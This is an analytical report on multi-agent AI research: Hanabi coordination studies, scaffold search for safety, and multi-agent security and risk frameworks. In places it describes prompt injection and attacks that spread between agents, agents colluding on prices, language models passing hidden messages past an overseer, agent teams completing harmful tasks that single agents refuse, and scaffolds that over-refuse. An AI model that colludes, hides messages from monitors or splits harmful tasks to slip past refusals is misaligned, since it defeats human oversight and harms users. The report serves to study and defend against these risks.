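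Off-Belief Learning came first in the two-player game without human data. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with no special training in Hanabi, scored less than half as much even after the researchers described the H-Group conventions to it. Its median score in two-player games was zero and its average was 9.91, so it scored zero in at least half of its games and must have averaged about 20 points in the rest. It seems to have either coordinated fairly well with its partner or done so badly enough to lose all three lives.

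With three players, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score of any agent tested, but it led the next agent by only 0.6 points and played 100 games, while the others played 1,000. A hundred games is too few to establish such a small lead when so many games end in either a high score or zero.

Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the human-like programs still need testing in games with people. According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026), researchers increasingly use imitations because human experiments cost so much. An earlier study, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), used people and gave every player a random username so that nobody knew who was an AI. Two AI agents did better overall with unfamiliar partners than human experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours. The experts did better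 than the agents when the partner was another expert, though the groups were small. An average score with a few human-like programs would not show this difference.

The challenge also linked an old benchmark to safety. Dizdarević and colleagues write that rigid conventions "can pose safety risks" if people cannot adapt to them, and they cite the 2019 Hanabi paper, which never uses the word "safety". Yet they write in their impact statement that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Even in 2025, Foerster's lab did not consistently present its coordination research as safety work.

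### Seventeen language models play Hanabi

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models, including DeepSeek-R1, at Hanabi. Each team consisted of two to five copies of one model, and each model played ten games at each team size.

The researchers described the game to the models in three ways. The simplest prompt gave the visible cards and what each player had learned directly from hints. The second added the possible colours and ranks of every card, strategy advice and an instruction to calculate probabilities. The third left out the lists of possible cards, so each model had to keep its own notes on what everyone knew and update them every turn.

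With the simplest prompt, reasoning models generally scored more than 13 points out of 25, while other models scored less than 10. The best models averaged about 15 to 18, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced human players. The models' scores are inflated because Ramesh and colleagues let a team keep its points after losing its last life. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in their two-player games, but 5.43 in the Oxford challenge when it had only the game state. The Oxford researchers scored a lost game as zero and paired the model with an agent that imitated a human player instead of a copy of itself, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the unfamiliar partner.

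Level 1 Off-Belief Learning agents, which take every hint literally, average almost 21 points in two-player games. The language models scored less, which suggests that they were missing clever conventions and failing to use all the information they had. Part of the problem was keeping track of the game, which an ordinary program could do for them. When models had to write their own notes, o3 lost about 1.2 points compared with the fuller prompt, Grok-3-mini lost 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about 3.7.

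Even with that help, the models played worse than strong human players, and Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the models cannot consistently infer what teammates intend. This fits earlier findings, summarised in *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026), that leading models can recognise that someone holds a false belief but struggle with beliefs about other beliefs. The finesse requires reasoning about such nested beliefs, since Ben has to consider what Ana expects him to conclude from Cleo's likely mistake.

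Language models seem to cope better with unfamiliar partners than the older self-play agents, which lost most of their points when they played with agents from other runs. Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini agent in teams where every other player was o4-mini. In the version with notes, these mixed teams scored between the all-Grok-3-mini teams, which averaged 14.9 points, and the all-o4-mini teams, which averaged 11.3.

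Ramesh and colleagues tried only one pair of models and call the evidence preliminary. But the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result in earlier tests. Although the best language-model agent, based on GPT-4-turbo, reached only about half the maximum score in Hanabi, language models did not get worse with new partners. They also matched or beat specially trained agents in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which players rely less on guessing each other's beliefs. Some of this robustness may come from a weakness, since an agent that uses few conventions has few that can clash with its partner's.

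Language models can also be trained on Hanabi. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports that BERT and DistilBERT, two small and fairly old language models, scored up to 23 in a text version of the game after such training. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on moves that another language model had rated. This added 7.5 points to its Hanabi score and brought it to within about three points of o4-mini. The training also raised the model's win rate from about 61 to 72 per cent in a different game, in which ten agents guess numbers that must add up to a hidden target.

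Ramesh and colleagues used recorded games for this training and suggest continuing it with self-play. Self-play produced the private codes in the older agents, so it may produce them again. The language model would start with human habits, but a shared reward would not require it to keep them.

This work was done outside Oxford, by researchers from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Maryland who also gave Hanabi a safety purpose. They introduce the game as a test of the social intelligence needed for "real-world human-AI alignment", and they warn that a model good at working out what others believe could use this skill for manipulation.

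### One hint too many

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game between two newer models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT 5.2, played with three colours, three ranks and a single life.

The yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT held a second yellow 1, now useless, which an earlier hint had identified as a 1. It had also just drawn the red 1, which it could play. Gemini gave a hint pointing out all of GPT's 1s, reasoning that the older card had already been identified as a 1, so the hint would identify the new card and let GPT play it.

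GPT interpreted the hint using the "Good Touch" principle, a convention among human players of hinting only at cards the team will eventually play. Under this convention, Gemini would not have hinted at a useless card, so both 1s had to be playable. GPT played the older card, and the team lost its only life and was left with a score of zero.

The mistake resembles the failures of 2019, but the convention came from human players rather than self-play. A model that has learned a human convention may still be paired with a partner that does not follow it. The researchers chose this game to illustrate a failure, and one game with a single life is weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

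### A search for safer teams of models

AgentBreeder is an example of FLAIR research presented as safety work from the start. Rosser and Foerster argued that alignment research had concentrated on single language models, although developers were increasingly combining several. They studied scaffolds, the programs that connect the models. A scaffold determines, for example, which model receives a question first, which one checks the answer and how many copies vote on it.

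Their search begins with seven hand-designed scaffolds. One has a model reason step by step, and another has several copies debate. Each scaffold gets scores for ability, $f_C$, and safety, $f_S$. The program then turns each scaffold's name and code into a list of 12 numbers, with similar designs getting similar numbers, and uses these lists to group the scaffolds.

Within each group, the program discards a scaffold $s$ only if another scaffold $s'$ scores at least as high on both capability, $f_C(s')\ge f_C(s)$, and safety, $f_S(s')\ge f_S(s)$, and strictly higher on at least one. The survivors form a Pareto front. One may be very capable but only moderately safe, and another the reverse. Choosing survivors from every group also stops one successful design from crowding out the rest.

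Next, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes ten new scaffolds. For each one, it either changes one survivor, following a short suggestion from the researchers, or combines two. The program scores the new scaffolds, adds them to the population and starts again. The defensive experiments ran for 20 rounds. The scaffolds ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which was not trained further, so any improvement came from how the scaffolds used it.

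To measure safety, Rosser and Foerster gave the scaffolds prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Another language model judged each answer with yes-or-no questions based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Rosser and Foerster ran three separate searches, each with a different test of ability: DROP for reading comprehension, MMLU for general knowledge and GPQA for difficult science questions. They also measured helpfulness with the TruthfulQA question set. For the final scores, they used 250 questions that they had not used in the search.

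The starting scaffolds scored at most 40.8 per cent for safety and between 85.2 and 87.2 per cent for helpfulness. The final scores below, in per cent, are for the best all-round scaffold each search found.

| Test of ability | Ability, best starting scaffold | Ability, new scaffold | Safety, new scaffold | Helpfulness, new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
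| GPQA | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety improvement of 79.4 per cent, which matches the average relative gain of these three scaffolds over the starting score of 40.8. The first two scaffolds more than doubled the safety score, while the third raised it by about 21 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance.

The abstract also says that the search maintained or improved ability, but the safest DROP scaffold scored 16 points below the best starting design at reading comprehension. The largest gain in ability, 21 per cent on GPQA, came from a scaffold whose helpfulness was only 57.6 per cent. The results show that changing the scaffold can make the same model much safer on this test, sometimes with considerable drawbacks, but not that one scaffold achieved all the best figures.

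Rosser and Foerster checked helpfulness separately and found that some scaffolds got high safety scores by refusing to answer. One scored 95.2 per cent for safety but only 49.6 per cent for helpfulness. They excluded such scaffolds when choosing the best ones. When they reversed the safety score in another experiment, the search found scaffolds that were less safe but about as capable as some of the starting designs.

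A later paper on a similar kind of search, *Harmony Harness* (2026), gives another reason for caution. One variant scored 100 per cent for safety on the 30 tasks used during the search, but none of the gain carried over to new tasks. Rosser and Foerster partly avoided this problem by testing on unseen questions, though these came from the benchmarks used in the search. They call their experiment a proof of concept and note its small populations and limited tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) nevertheless cites the 79.4 per cent figure as evidence that scaffold design has a major influence on safety, without mentioning that the gains were uneven.

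AgentBreeder doesn't use the older Oxford methods for teaching agents to cooperate. The models inside a scaffold are copies of one model working on the same question, and they don't learn from each other or serve different users. In that respect, the setting is closer to the StarCraft battles than to the open web that Rosser and Foerster gave as their motivation. Rosser and Foerster suggest mixing different models in future work. The project does have links to the AI safety community through the London Initiative for Safe AI and Arcadia Impact, which provided workspace and feedback.

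### Grants for research on language models

The Cooperative AI Foundation began to fund research on language models at about the time they became widely used. Its list of grants, last updated in December 2024, has twelve entries. Neither of the two grants that began in 2021 was described as involving language models. One went to FLAIR for machine learning with several agents, and the other went to the Carnegie Mellon laboratory for decision and game theory.

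The first Cooperative AI Foundation project to mention language models began in 2023 at the University of Washington and Berkeley. Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine were to study how language models negotiate, deceive and reason about other agents, partly so that people could defend themselves against models capable of deception or coercion. In 2024 the foundation supported two more projects involving language models. A University of Michigan project aims to measure cooperation among both trained agents and language-model agents. A University of Washington project studies how norms for sharing a limited resource emerge among agents that can talk.

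The Foundation kept funding reinforcement learning. In 2023 it paid for a contest based on Melting Pot, an existing set of tests for trained agents, and the contest attracted 672 entries from 117 teams. It also funded work on opponent shaping that year, and in 2024 it gave Harvard a grant for multi-agent reinforcement learning. By 2024 the Foundation had added language models to the subjects it funded, but only three of the twelve grants mention them.

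In *The Science of Agent Networks*, the Cooperative AI Foundation now calls for research on large populations of advanced AI agents, including how attacks spread from one agent to another and whether a group can pursue goals that none of its members has. Researchers could still use reinforcement learning to study these questions, but the Foundation is especially interested in tests in realistic settings.

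These grants show that research topics also changed outside Oxford. They are weaker evidence about what caused the change, because the Foundation has close ties to Oxford and researchers choose what to propose. The simplest explanation is that funders and researchers were both responding to the new technology.

### How much of FLAIR's work is about safety

The University of Oxford biography on the AI Governance Initiative's website describes FLAIR as "focused on developing safe and scalable machine learning methods". Without the word "safe", the description could fit a laboratory that only wants to make AI more capable.

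There seems to be no published count of the lab's papers by purpose, so we can only judge from examples. Rosser and Foerster cite two 2024 papers that Foerster co-authored. *Rainbow Teaming* is safety research on automatically generating prompts that expose a model's weaknesses. *The AI Scientist* is about automating scientific discovery, and its aim is greater capability. AgentBreeder is safety research too, though it is also meant to improve capability.

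Research on zero-shot coordination has also continued, with Wolski and colleagues still studying Other-Play in 2026. They acknowledge the public grant that replaced Foerster's European award. The grant partly funds Foerster and fully funds Johannes Forkel, who also worked on the Hanabi challenge. Research like this could make AI safer for people to work with, but its direct result is an agent that cooperates better.

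In *Deep RL and the future of AI*, Cashin-Garbutt (2025) introduced an interview with Foerster by describing reinforcement learning that runs many times faster, multi-agent learning, meta-learning (learning how to learn) and the discovery of new training environments. Together with the papers, her description suggests that safety is a real but smaller part of FLAIR's work, and that most of the research aims to make learning systems more capable or efficient. A full count of FLAIR's papers could change that estimate.

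The description of FLAIR is already partly out of date, because in 2026 FLAIR and Whiteson's group joined three other British groups in the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), with Foerster as founding director. BOLD is one of two laboratories that will share £60 million of public money over six years. Its three main research areas are new ways to train AI with less computing power, systems that learn to work with people, and robots that learn under real-world limits. Safety is not one of them, although the University of Oxford says in its announcement that BOLD's systems should "operate safely and effectively in the real world".

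The second area continues Foerster's interest in cooperation between people and machines. But BOLD also aims to go beyond language-model agents. Jim Naismith, who heads Oxford's science division, says in the university's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches* that the lab will look for breakthroughs "outside the current LLM approach".

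## Multi-agent security: a field defined from Oxford

FLAIR treats safety as one subject among several, while Schroeder de Witt set out to build a whole field around it. On 16 December 2023, he and five co-organisers held a workshop at NeurIPS in New Orleans called "Multi-Agent Security: Security as Key to AI Safety". They had issued the call for papers in August, so he had turned to security by the last year of his Cooperative AI Foundation grant.

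### A workshop with room for older research

Mehta (2023), one of the organisers, wrote in the announcement *Multi-Agent Security Workshop* that people in cyber security, AI capabilities, safety and policy had few places to share what they knew. The workshop's website, MASEC (short for multi-agent security), describes security as "the foundation of cooperation among AI agents, humans, institutions, and nations". The organisers asked what would protect agents and people once agents were cooperating, whereas Dafoe and colleagues had asked what skills agents need to cooperate.

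Their very broad list of suggested topics, in MASEC's *Submissions* (2023), includes attacks on AI systems, privacy, detecting coercion, collusion in markets and the political economy of the field. "Multi-Agent Learning & Reinforcement Learning" comes under foundational research, alongside "AI Safety views on multi-agent security". Coordination among AI systems, and between AI systems and people, comes under preventing involuntary failures, along with privacy breaches and network congestion.

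A researcher on zero-shot coordination could therefore have submitted existing work. The organisers also accepted short versions of papers already submitted to other conferences. This made it easy to present multi-agent learning as safety research without running a new experiment, a practice that the $10 million funding call of 2026 would later rule out.

The programme also included work by people who had researched opponent shaping. Lu and Willi, who had developed M-FOS with Schroeder de Witt and Foerster, co-wrote one contribution with five others. Lewis Hammond co-wrote another, and Chandler Smith, who later became Schroeder de Witt's doctoral student, co-wrote a third.

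### From one author to twenty-four

In May 2025 Schroeder de Witt published the first version of *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* on his own. The April 2026 version has 24 authors, whose affiliations include Carnegie Mellon University, the Alan Turing Institute, the software company SAP and the chip company Qualcomm. Smith is one of them, as is Klaudia Krawiecka, who had helped organise the workshop.

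Schroeder de Witt and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one with at least two AI agents that act autonomously and affect each other by exchanging messages or changing a shared environment. Each agent may have private information. The agents typically pursue goals, their own or somebody else's, and adapt to what happens around them. A squad of StarCraft Marines would meet the main conditions. But Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that modern systems differ from older ones because their agents can reason flexibly and often communicate in ordinary language rather than through a fixed set of signals.

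They define multi-agent security as the study of threats that interaction between agents creates or worsens. The field also covers defences and their costs, the design of safe protocols and environments, and the places where agents deal with people and institutions. It includes "any entity or process that can affect or be affected by the agent society", even a phishing attack on a software developer. It is hard to think of a security problem involving AI agents that this definition would exclude. Dafoe and colleagues had worried about the same kind of vagueness when they named Cooperative AI.

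Both versions make the same case for a distinct field and conclude in almost the same words, but the later one is more practical. The 2025 version ended with a speculative vision of security among decentralised superintelligent systems. In 2026 this became an epilogue, and a long discussion of governance replaced it. The 2026 version also covers agents that rewrite their own memory and agents that control household or industrial devices. In 2025 Schroeder de Witt wrote that, as far as he knew, developers of leading models tested them only individually. A year later he and his co-authors cited two new benchmarks for attacks on systems of agents, but still considered the coverage far from complete.

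He now pursues this agenda at the Oxford Witt Lab. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Witt Lab Projects* describes the lab's student projects as being at "the frontier of AI capability, safety, and security". The group has also studied hard-to-detect threats, including covert coordination between agents.

### A leak made of permitted steps

The survey's central claim is that security is "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are each safe can form an unsafe system. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues added one of the simplest examples in 2026. An agent may have permission to read a private file and separate permission to write to a public place, but if it reads the file and then writes what it read to the public place, the private information gets out.

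With several agents, the leak can be harder to see. Suppose a patient's assistant agent has permission to read her medical notes, which it needs to book the right appointment, and to write to a calendar that her employer's scheduling agent can read. The assistant reads the notes and enters "chemotherapy, three hours" in the calendar. The scheduling agent then tells her manager why she will be away.

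Every step was permitted, and none of the agents was malicious. An inspector who checked them one at a time would find no violation, because the rules apply to single actions, while privacy depends on the whole route the information takes. To prevent the leak, some part of the system has to keep a record that the words in the calendar came from a medical file.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues claim only that safe agents do not guarantee a safe group, and a single example like this one is enough to establish that. Experiments are needed to show how often this matters in practice. Securing individual agents may still be useful, and a group is not always less safe than a single agent. They say designers might also make a group more robust than a single agent, since its members can catch each other's mistakes.

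### Threats with and without an attacker

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues sort the threats into ten classes, which overlap. They include:

| Class of threat | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Privacy and information integrity | Agents pass private information to the wrong partner, or pass on false information |
| Collusion | Agents work together against people or other agents |
| Swarm attacks | Many agents act at once, for example by flooding a website with requests |
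| Heterogeneous attacks | Different agents each carry out part of a harmful task |
| Cascades | A malicious instruction or false claim spreads from agent to agent |
| Conflict and mixed motives | Agents that pursue their own interests destabilise a market or use up a shared resource |
| Physical threats | One robot's false sensor readings corrupt a map that the whole fleet uses |
| Sociotechnical threats | Several agents repeat a claim, and people take them for independent sources |

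Several of these threats don't need an attacker, though traditional security usually begins with one. Trading programs that each pursue a profit can together cause a crash, as happened in the American stock market in 2010. A defender needs to know whether a harm comes from a hostile person, an agent that learned a bad strategy or the way agents interact, because the remedy differs. For example, blocking a user's account won't help if the harm comes from a badly chosen reward.

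Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also describe eight ways in which attacks vary, such as how far they spread, how long they take and whether anyone can undo the damage. Their example of a slow attack is opponent shaping, which needs many interactions that may each look harmless. They point out that a company can cancel a stolen password but can't make the thief forget what he has already read. They would most want a person to approve actions beforehand when those actions can't be undone.

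### Defences and what they cost

A system whose agents can't read anything, write anything or talk to each other would be very secure but useless. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call this the trade-off between security and utility. Security goals can also conflict with each other. For example, the more closely a company monitors its agents' messages to catch attacks, the more private information it collects.

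One approach is to design the environment so that some harmful actions are impossible, whatever the agents decide. CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, does this to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. It uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted emails and web pages but has no tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every action.

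A rule like this could stop the leak in the calendar example. The program would record that the word "chemotherapy" came from the medical notes, and could keep it out of anything the employer's agent would see. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL blocked nearly all the prompt injections in a standard test while completing a comparable share of its tasks. It works less well when the right plan depends on the content of the untrusted material, and nobody has yet worked out how to protect a network of agents in this way.

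Protocols, the shared rules for exchanging messages, could provide some protection between agents with different owners. Two are now widely used. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent connects agents to each other. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues object that neither was designed mainly for security. Both help agents find each other's services and exchange messages, but neither has built-in limits on what agents may do or a reliable record of who did what. The survey also proposes using cryptographic methods, such as one that lets an agent prove a claim without revealing the private data behind it. It is unclear how to apply these methods to free-form conversation, where nobody can say in advance which words will need protection.

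Monitoring can catch some of what gets through. Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) built three "firewalls" around an assistant that plans trips by talking to other companies' agents. The first turns incoming messages into a fixed format, the second withholds personal details that the task doesn't require, and the third checks each proposed action. According to the survey, the share of private data leaked fell from 70 per cent to under 2 per cent, and the success rate of attempts to make the assistant delete calendar entries fell from 45 per cent to zero. The researchers generated the firewalls automatically from records of simulated conversations, some of them hostile, so the figures may overstate how well the firewalls work against attacks very different from those in the records.

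Peigné and colleagues (2025) tried a defence that required fewer resources. They used a simulated chemical laboratory with seven language-model agents, where a malicious instruction could pass from one agent to the next and end in an explosion. They gave the agents a false memory of having safely handled such an instruction before. In one version, the memory also included warning the other agents.

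| Defence | No explosion, per cent | Accepted unusual but harmless requests, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 87.1 |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| Memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0 | 87.6 |

These figures, which the survey reports, show better security with no loss of cooperation. Elsewhere in the survey, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say this kind of defence reduces "cooperative efficiency". That may be true of other defences in the experiment, but the figures for the false memories don't support it. Even with the better version, one run in ten ended in an explosion.

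Telling agents to behave may achieve little when they have a reason not to. Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents run competing firms in a simulated market. Instructing the agents not to collude made no measurable difference, and they still ended up with the high prices expected of a cartel. Collusion fell when the researchers added a program that recorded the agents' behaviour and imposed penalties for breaking published rules. This fits the Cooperative AI agenda's argument that cooperation depends on institutions as well as on the agents' own skills, though here the institution had to prevent a kind of cooperation.

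Outside a simulation, the hard part is getting everyone to adopt such measures. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that a company that pays for good monitoring bears the whole cost, while others get most of the benefit. One careless company can also endanger every agent that connects to its tools. They conclude that voluntary guidelines probably won't provide enough protection. They add that the European Union's AI Act doesn't mention multi-agent risks, and that current law tends to hold a single developer or operator responsible.

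### The same model in thirteen arrangements

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which Schroeder de Witt co-authored, provides the best direct evidence from the Oxford Witt Lab that a group can be less safe than its members. The researchers gave harmful requests to a single language-model agent and to teams built from the same model, and counted how often each completed the task. The requests involved using a web browser, writing code or operating a desktop computer. Across 13 arrangements, the researchers varied the agents' roles, who could talk to whom and what each agent could remember.

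Their main model was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks it completed in six of the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| A planner and one worker | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| A planner and two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| A planner and four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
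| Four specialists in a chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Four specialists who all talk to each other | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

In the browser tests, the single agent refused three quarters of the harmful requests at the planning stage. With a planner and two specialists, refusals at that stage fell to 40 per cent. Hagag and colleagues think this happened because the planner divided up each task without judging whether it was safe, while the specialists saw only small pieces that looked harmless. The result for the last arrangement fits this explanation. Every agent could see the whole request, and the team completed fewer harmful browser tasks than the single agent.

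No arrangement was safest in every setting. The chain was moderately risky in the browser but by far the riskiest for writing code, perhaps because each agent treated the previous one's output as a legitimate specification. Letting agents see everything their teammates had done helped consistently in only one of six comparisons. There are too few desktop results to conclude much, since the difference between 4.5 and 15.9 per cent is only five tasks.

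Hagag and colleagues stress that the riskier browser teams were also slightly better at harmless tasks, so a company that tested only performance would have no warning. But the team with two specialists completed only one more of the 42 harmless browser tasks than the single agent did. For writing code, the team's success rate fell from 58 to 42 per cent. It is safer to conclude that good performance is little evidence of security than that the teams became more capable and more dangerous together.

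The choice of model mattered at least as much as the arrangement. GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, completed at most 3 per cent of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the coding ones. Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, increased its completion rate on the browser tasks from 9 to 40 per cent when it worked as a planner with two specialists. Better safety training for individual models may therefore remove much of the problem that Hagag and colleagues found, though they report that even the stronger models became somewhat more vulnerable in some of the desktop tests.

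Other language models scored the results, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. In their final check, which covered a tenth of the remaining records, they disagreed with 7 per cent of the scores. Errors at that rate could not explain a jump from 10 to 38 per cent, but they could explain some of the smaller differences in the table.

The study covers only part of its field. The attacker was always the user, and every agent in a team ran on the same model and worked for the same person. Hagag and colleagues did not test any dedicated defence, such as an extra agent that reviews the whole task. *SoK* (2026), a later survey of the security of language-model teams, also concludes that the same design may raise or lower the risk depending on the models, the roles and what needs protecting.

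### What multi-agent learning and cryptography supplied

The field's interest in learning, incentives and conflict comes from multi-agent research. Schroeder de Witt had helped to develop QMIX and similar algorithms during his doctorate, according to the listing for his January 2024 talk. Its researchers recast opponent shaping as a possible form of attack, and the mixed-motive games of the Cooperative AI agenda as a class of threats. They used OpenAI's earlier hide-and-seek experiments, in which learning agents discovered tricks that nobody had taught them, as evidence that agents can exploit a system without an attacker's help.

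A method from Whiteson's group has found a new use too. In 2018 Foerster, Whiteson and three co-authors tackled the question of which agent had earned a team's shared reward. They compared what the team did with what it might have done if only one agent had chosen differently:

$$A^a(s,\mathbf{u})=Q(s,\mathbf{u})-\sum_{u'}\pi^a(u'\mid\tau^a)\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},u')\big)$$

Here $Q(s,\mathbf{u})$ is the expected total reward when the team takes joint action $\mathbf{u}$ in state $s$. The sum averages this reward over the actions $u'$ that agent $a$ might have taken, weighted by its policy $\pi^a$ given its history $\tau^a$, while the other agents' actions $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ stay the same. A positive result means the agent's choice was better for the team than its usual behaviour.

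Schroeder de Witt and colleagues discuss using such methods to assign blame instead of credit, by identifying which agent caused a security failure. They explain that the methods would need changes, because the methods assume that agents share a known reward and take part honestly, while an agent that has done something wrong may hide its contribution.

Multi-agent security took the habit of planning for the worst case from cryptography and computer security. Security researchers ask what the most capable attacker could do, and usually assume that all the compromised machines are working together, whereas a StarCraft experiment measures the average result against one fixed script. Signed records, which show who sent a message, also come from cryptography and computer security, as do methods for computing a joint result without sharing private data. Multi-agent learning had little use for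 such tools while every agent belonged to the same experimenter.

### How new the field is

The University of Oxford describes multi-agent security as "a field he recently defined" in its profile of Schroeder de Witt, and Schmidt Sciences credits him in similar terms. Oxford employs him and Schmidt Sciences funds him, so neither is independent. Hagag and colleagues, including Schroeder de Witt, acknowledge that security in multi-agent systems "has a long history".

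Some of that history concerns distributed systems, in which many computers work together. Researchers have known since the early 1980s how such computers can reach agreement even when some of them send false messages. The guarantees of these methods depend on messages with fixed meanings and on a clear difference between following the protocol and breaking it. In the calendar example, every agent follows its rules, so there is no faulty agent to outvote. The guarantees still help with identifying agents and protecting records, but they don't cover this kind of failure.

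Game theorists have also worked on security for a long time. In a typical security game, a defender commits to a random schedule of patrols or checks, and an attacker then chooses the best response. In 2008 Pita and colleagues described ARMOR, a system of this kind that Los Angeles International Airport was already using. Other researchers were applying reinforcement learning to computer intrusion detection by 2000, and by 2005 some had modelled intrusion detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. Security researchers were therefore studying learning agents before the field had its name. Most of these models list the players and their possible moves beforehand, which is hard to do for agents that can write their own programs and talk about anything.

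Existing work on AI security is the closest competitor to multi-agent security. Much of it tests one model at a time, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say, but by 2026 some of it dealt with several agents. They cite a threat guide for multi-agent systems from the security organisation OWASP, a Microsoft list of 27 kinds of failure that includes attacks across several agents, and other groups' papers on how attacks pass between agents that trust each other. They distinguish their own work by its focus on threats that interaction makes possible but that few people have yet seen in practice. This is a difference of emphasis, and it makes their work harder to test because there are few real incidents to compare it with.

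Schroeder de Witt and colleagues go too far when they call the problem "structurally different from anything preceding it". CaMeL, one of the most promising defences they describe, applies established principles of software security to language models. Their claim is stronger if limited to language-model agents that belong to different people, communicate in ordinary language and can cause harm together while each follows its own rules. Each of the older fields deals with part of that problem, and the 2023 workshop was an early attempt to bring their researchers together to work on it.

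## How multi-agent failures came to be described as catastrophic risks

At the 2023 workshop on multi-agent security, Hammond gave a keynote about a forthcoming report. He was research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation and a doctoral student at Oxford. In his abstract, he argued that advanced AI agents would soon be interacting with each other, "including in high-stakes situations", and that too few people were working on the dangers. The Foundation published the report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, in February 2025.

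The report by Hammond and colleagues has 44 authors, of whom four gave Oxford as an affiliation and seven gave Google DeepMind. But the Oxford authors had prominent roles. Hammond led the report and its section on collusion, Foerster led the section on miscoordination, and Schroeder de Witt led the one on security. Sumeet Motwani contributed the driving experiment with the ambulance. The project followed discussions in 2023 with members of the British government body now called the AI Security Institute, so the authors probably had policymakers in mind from the start.

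### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' goals | What people want | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | Two Hanabi agents from separate training runs misread each other's hints |
| Conflict | Partly different | Cooperation | Two agents keep defecting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma |
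| Collusion | Usually partly different, sometimes the same | Competition or independence | Rival firms' pricing programs keep prices high |

Miscoordination requires agents to have identical goals. Hanabi players share one score, so a pair that loses because of a misread hint has miscoordinated. Two agents competing for a single prize do not fit the definition, because each aims for a different winner.

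"Conflict" has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech. When agents' goals partly overlap, it covers any outcome in which one agent could do better without another doing worse. (Economists say such an outcome is not on the Pareto frontier.) Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore a conflict, even though neither agent has attacked the other. Language models can fail in a similar way. Piatti and colleagues (2024) had 15 models manage shared resources such as a fishing lake, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases.

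This definition covers waste but not unfairness. If one agent always defects and the other always cooperates, the victim can gain only if the exploiter loses, so the outcome does not count as conflict. M-FOS came close to this when it exploited a naive learner, which could have gained only about 0.16 points a round without M-FOS losing any. Yet Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion as forms of conflict. Both are worth worrying about, but the definition leaves out much of what is wrong with them.

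Collusion is cooperation that people do not want because it harms those outside the group. Firms in a cartel are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. Each could win customers by cutting its price, but all of them earn more if none does. An agent that plays tit-for-tat would help hold a cartel together, because it would answer a rival's price cut with one of its own. The LOLA experiments treated the same behaviour as a success.

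Collusion could also undermine AI safety measures, many of which use one AI system to check another. Motwani and colleagues (2024) tested whether one language model could pass a hidden message to another without an equally capable overseer detecting it. GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time and the older GPT-3.5 18 per cent, although nobody had trained them to do it.

### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues then describe seven conditions that can lead to any of these failures. The table gives an example of each condition from their report. "Observed" means the example happened outside an experiment, "simulated" means researchers produced it in a test, and "conjectured" means neither has happened.

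| Risk factor | How it can cause harm | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents gain by hiding what they know or misleading others | A trading agent learned to distort a financial benchmark for profit | Simulated |
| Network effects | Errors and attacks spread from agent to agent | One malicious image spread through a large network of agents | Simulated |
| Selection pressures | Training, or competition for users, favours harmful behaviour | Over successive generations, GPT-4 agents cooperated less, while Claude agents kept cooperating | Simulated |
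| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in a loop | The American stock market crash of May 2010 | Observed, with simpler programs |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats that nobody can call off | The Soviet "Dead Hand", built to ensure nuclear retaliation if the leadership were incapacitated | System observed, disaster conjectured |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | None with advanced AI | Conjectured |
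| Multi-agent security | Interaction creates new ways to attack | Two models together wrote vulnerable code in 43 per cent of attempts, while single models managed under 3 per cent | Simulated |

The factors overlap and can reinforce each other. For example, two agents may come into conflict because each has private information. The conflict may then escalate as each reacts to the other, and continue because neither trusts the other to keep an agreement.

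### From dearer petrol to disaster

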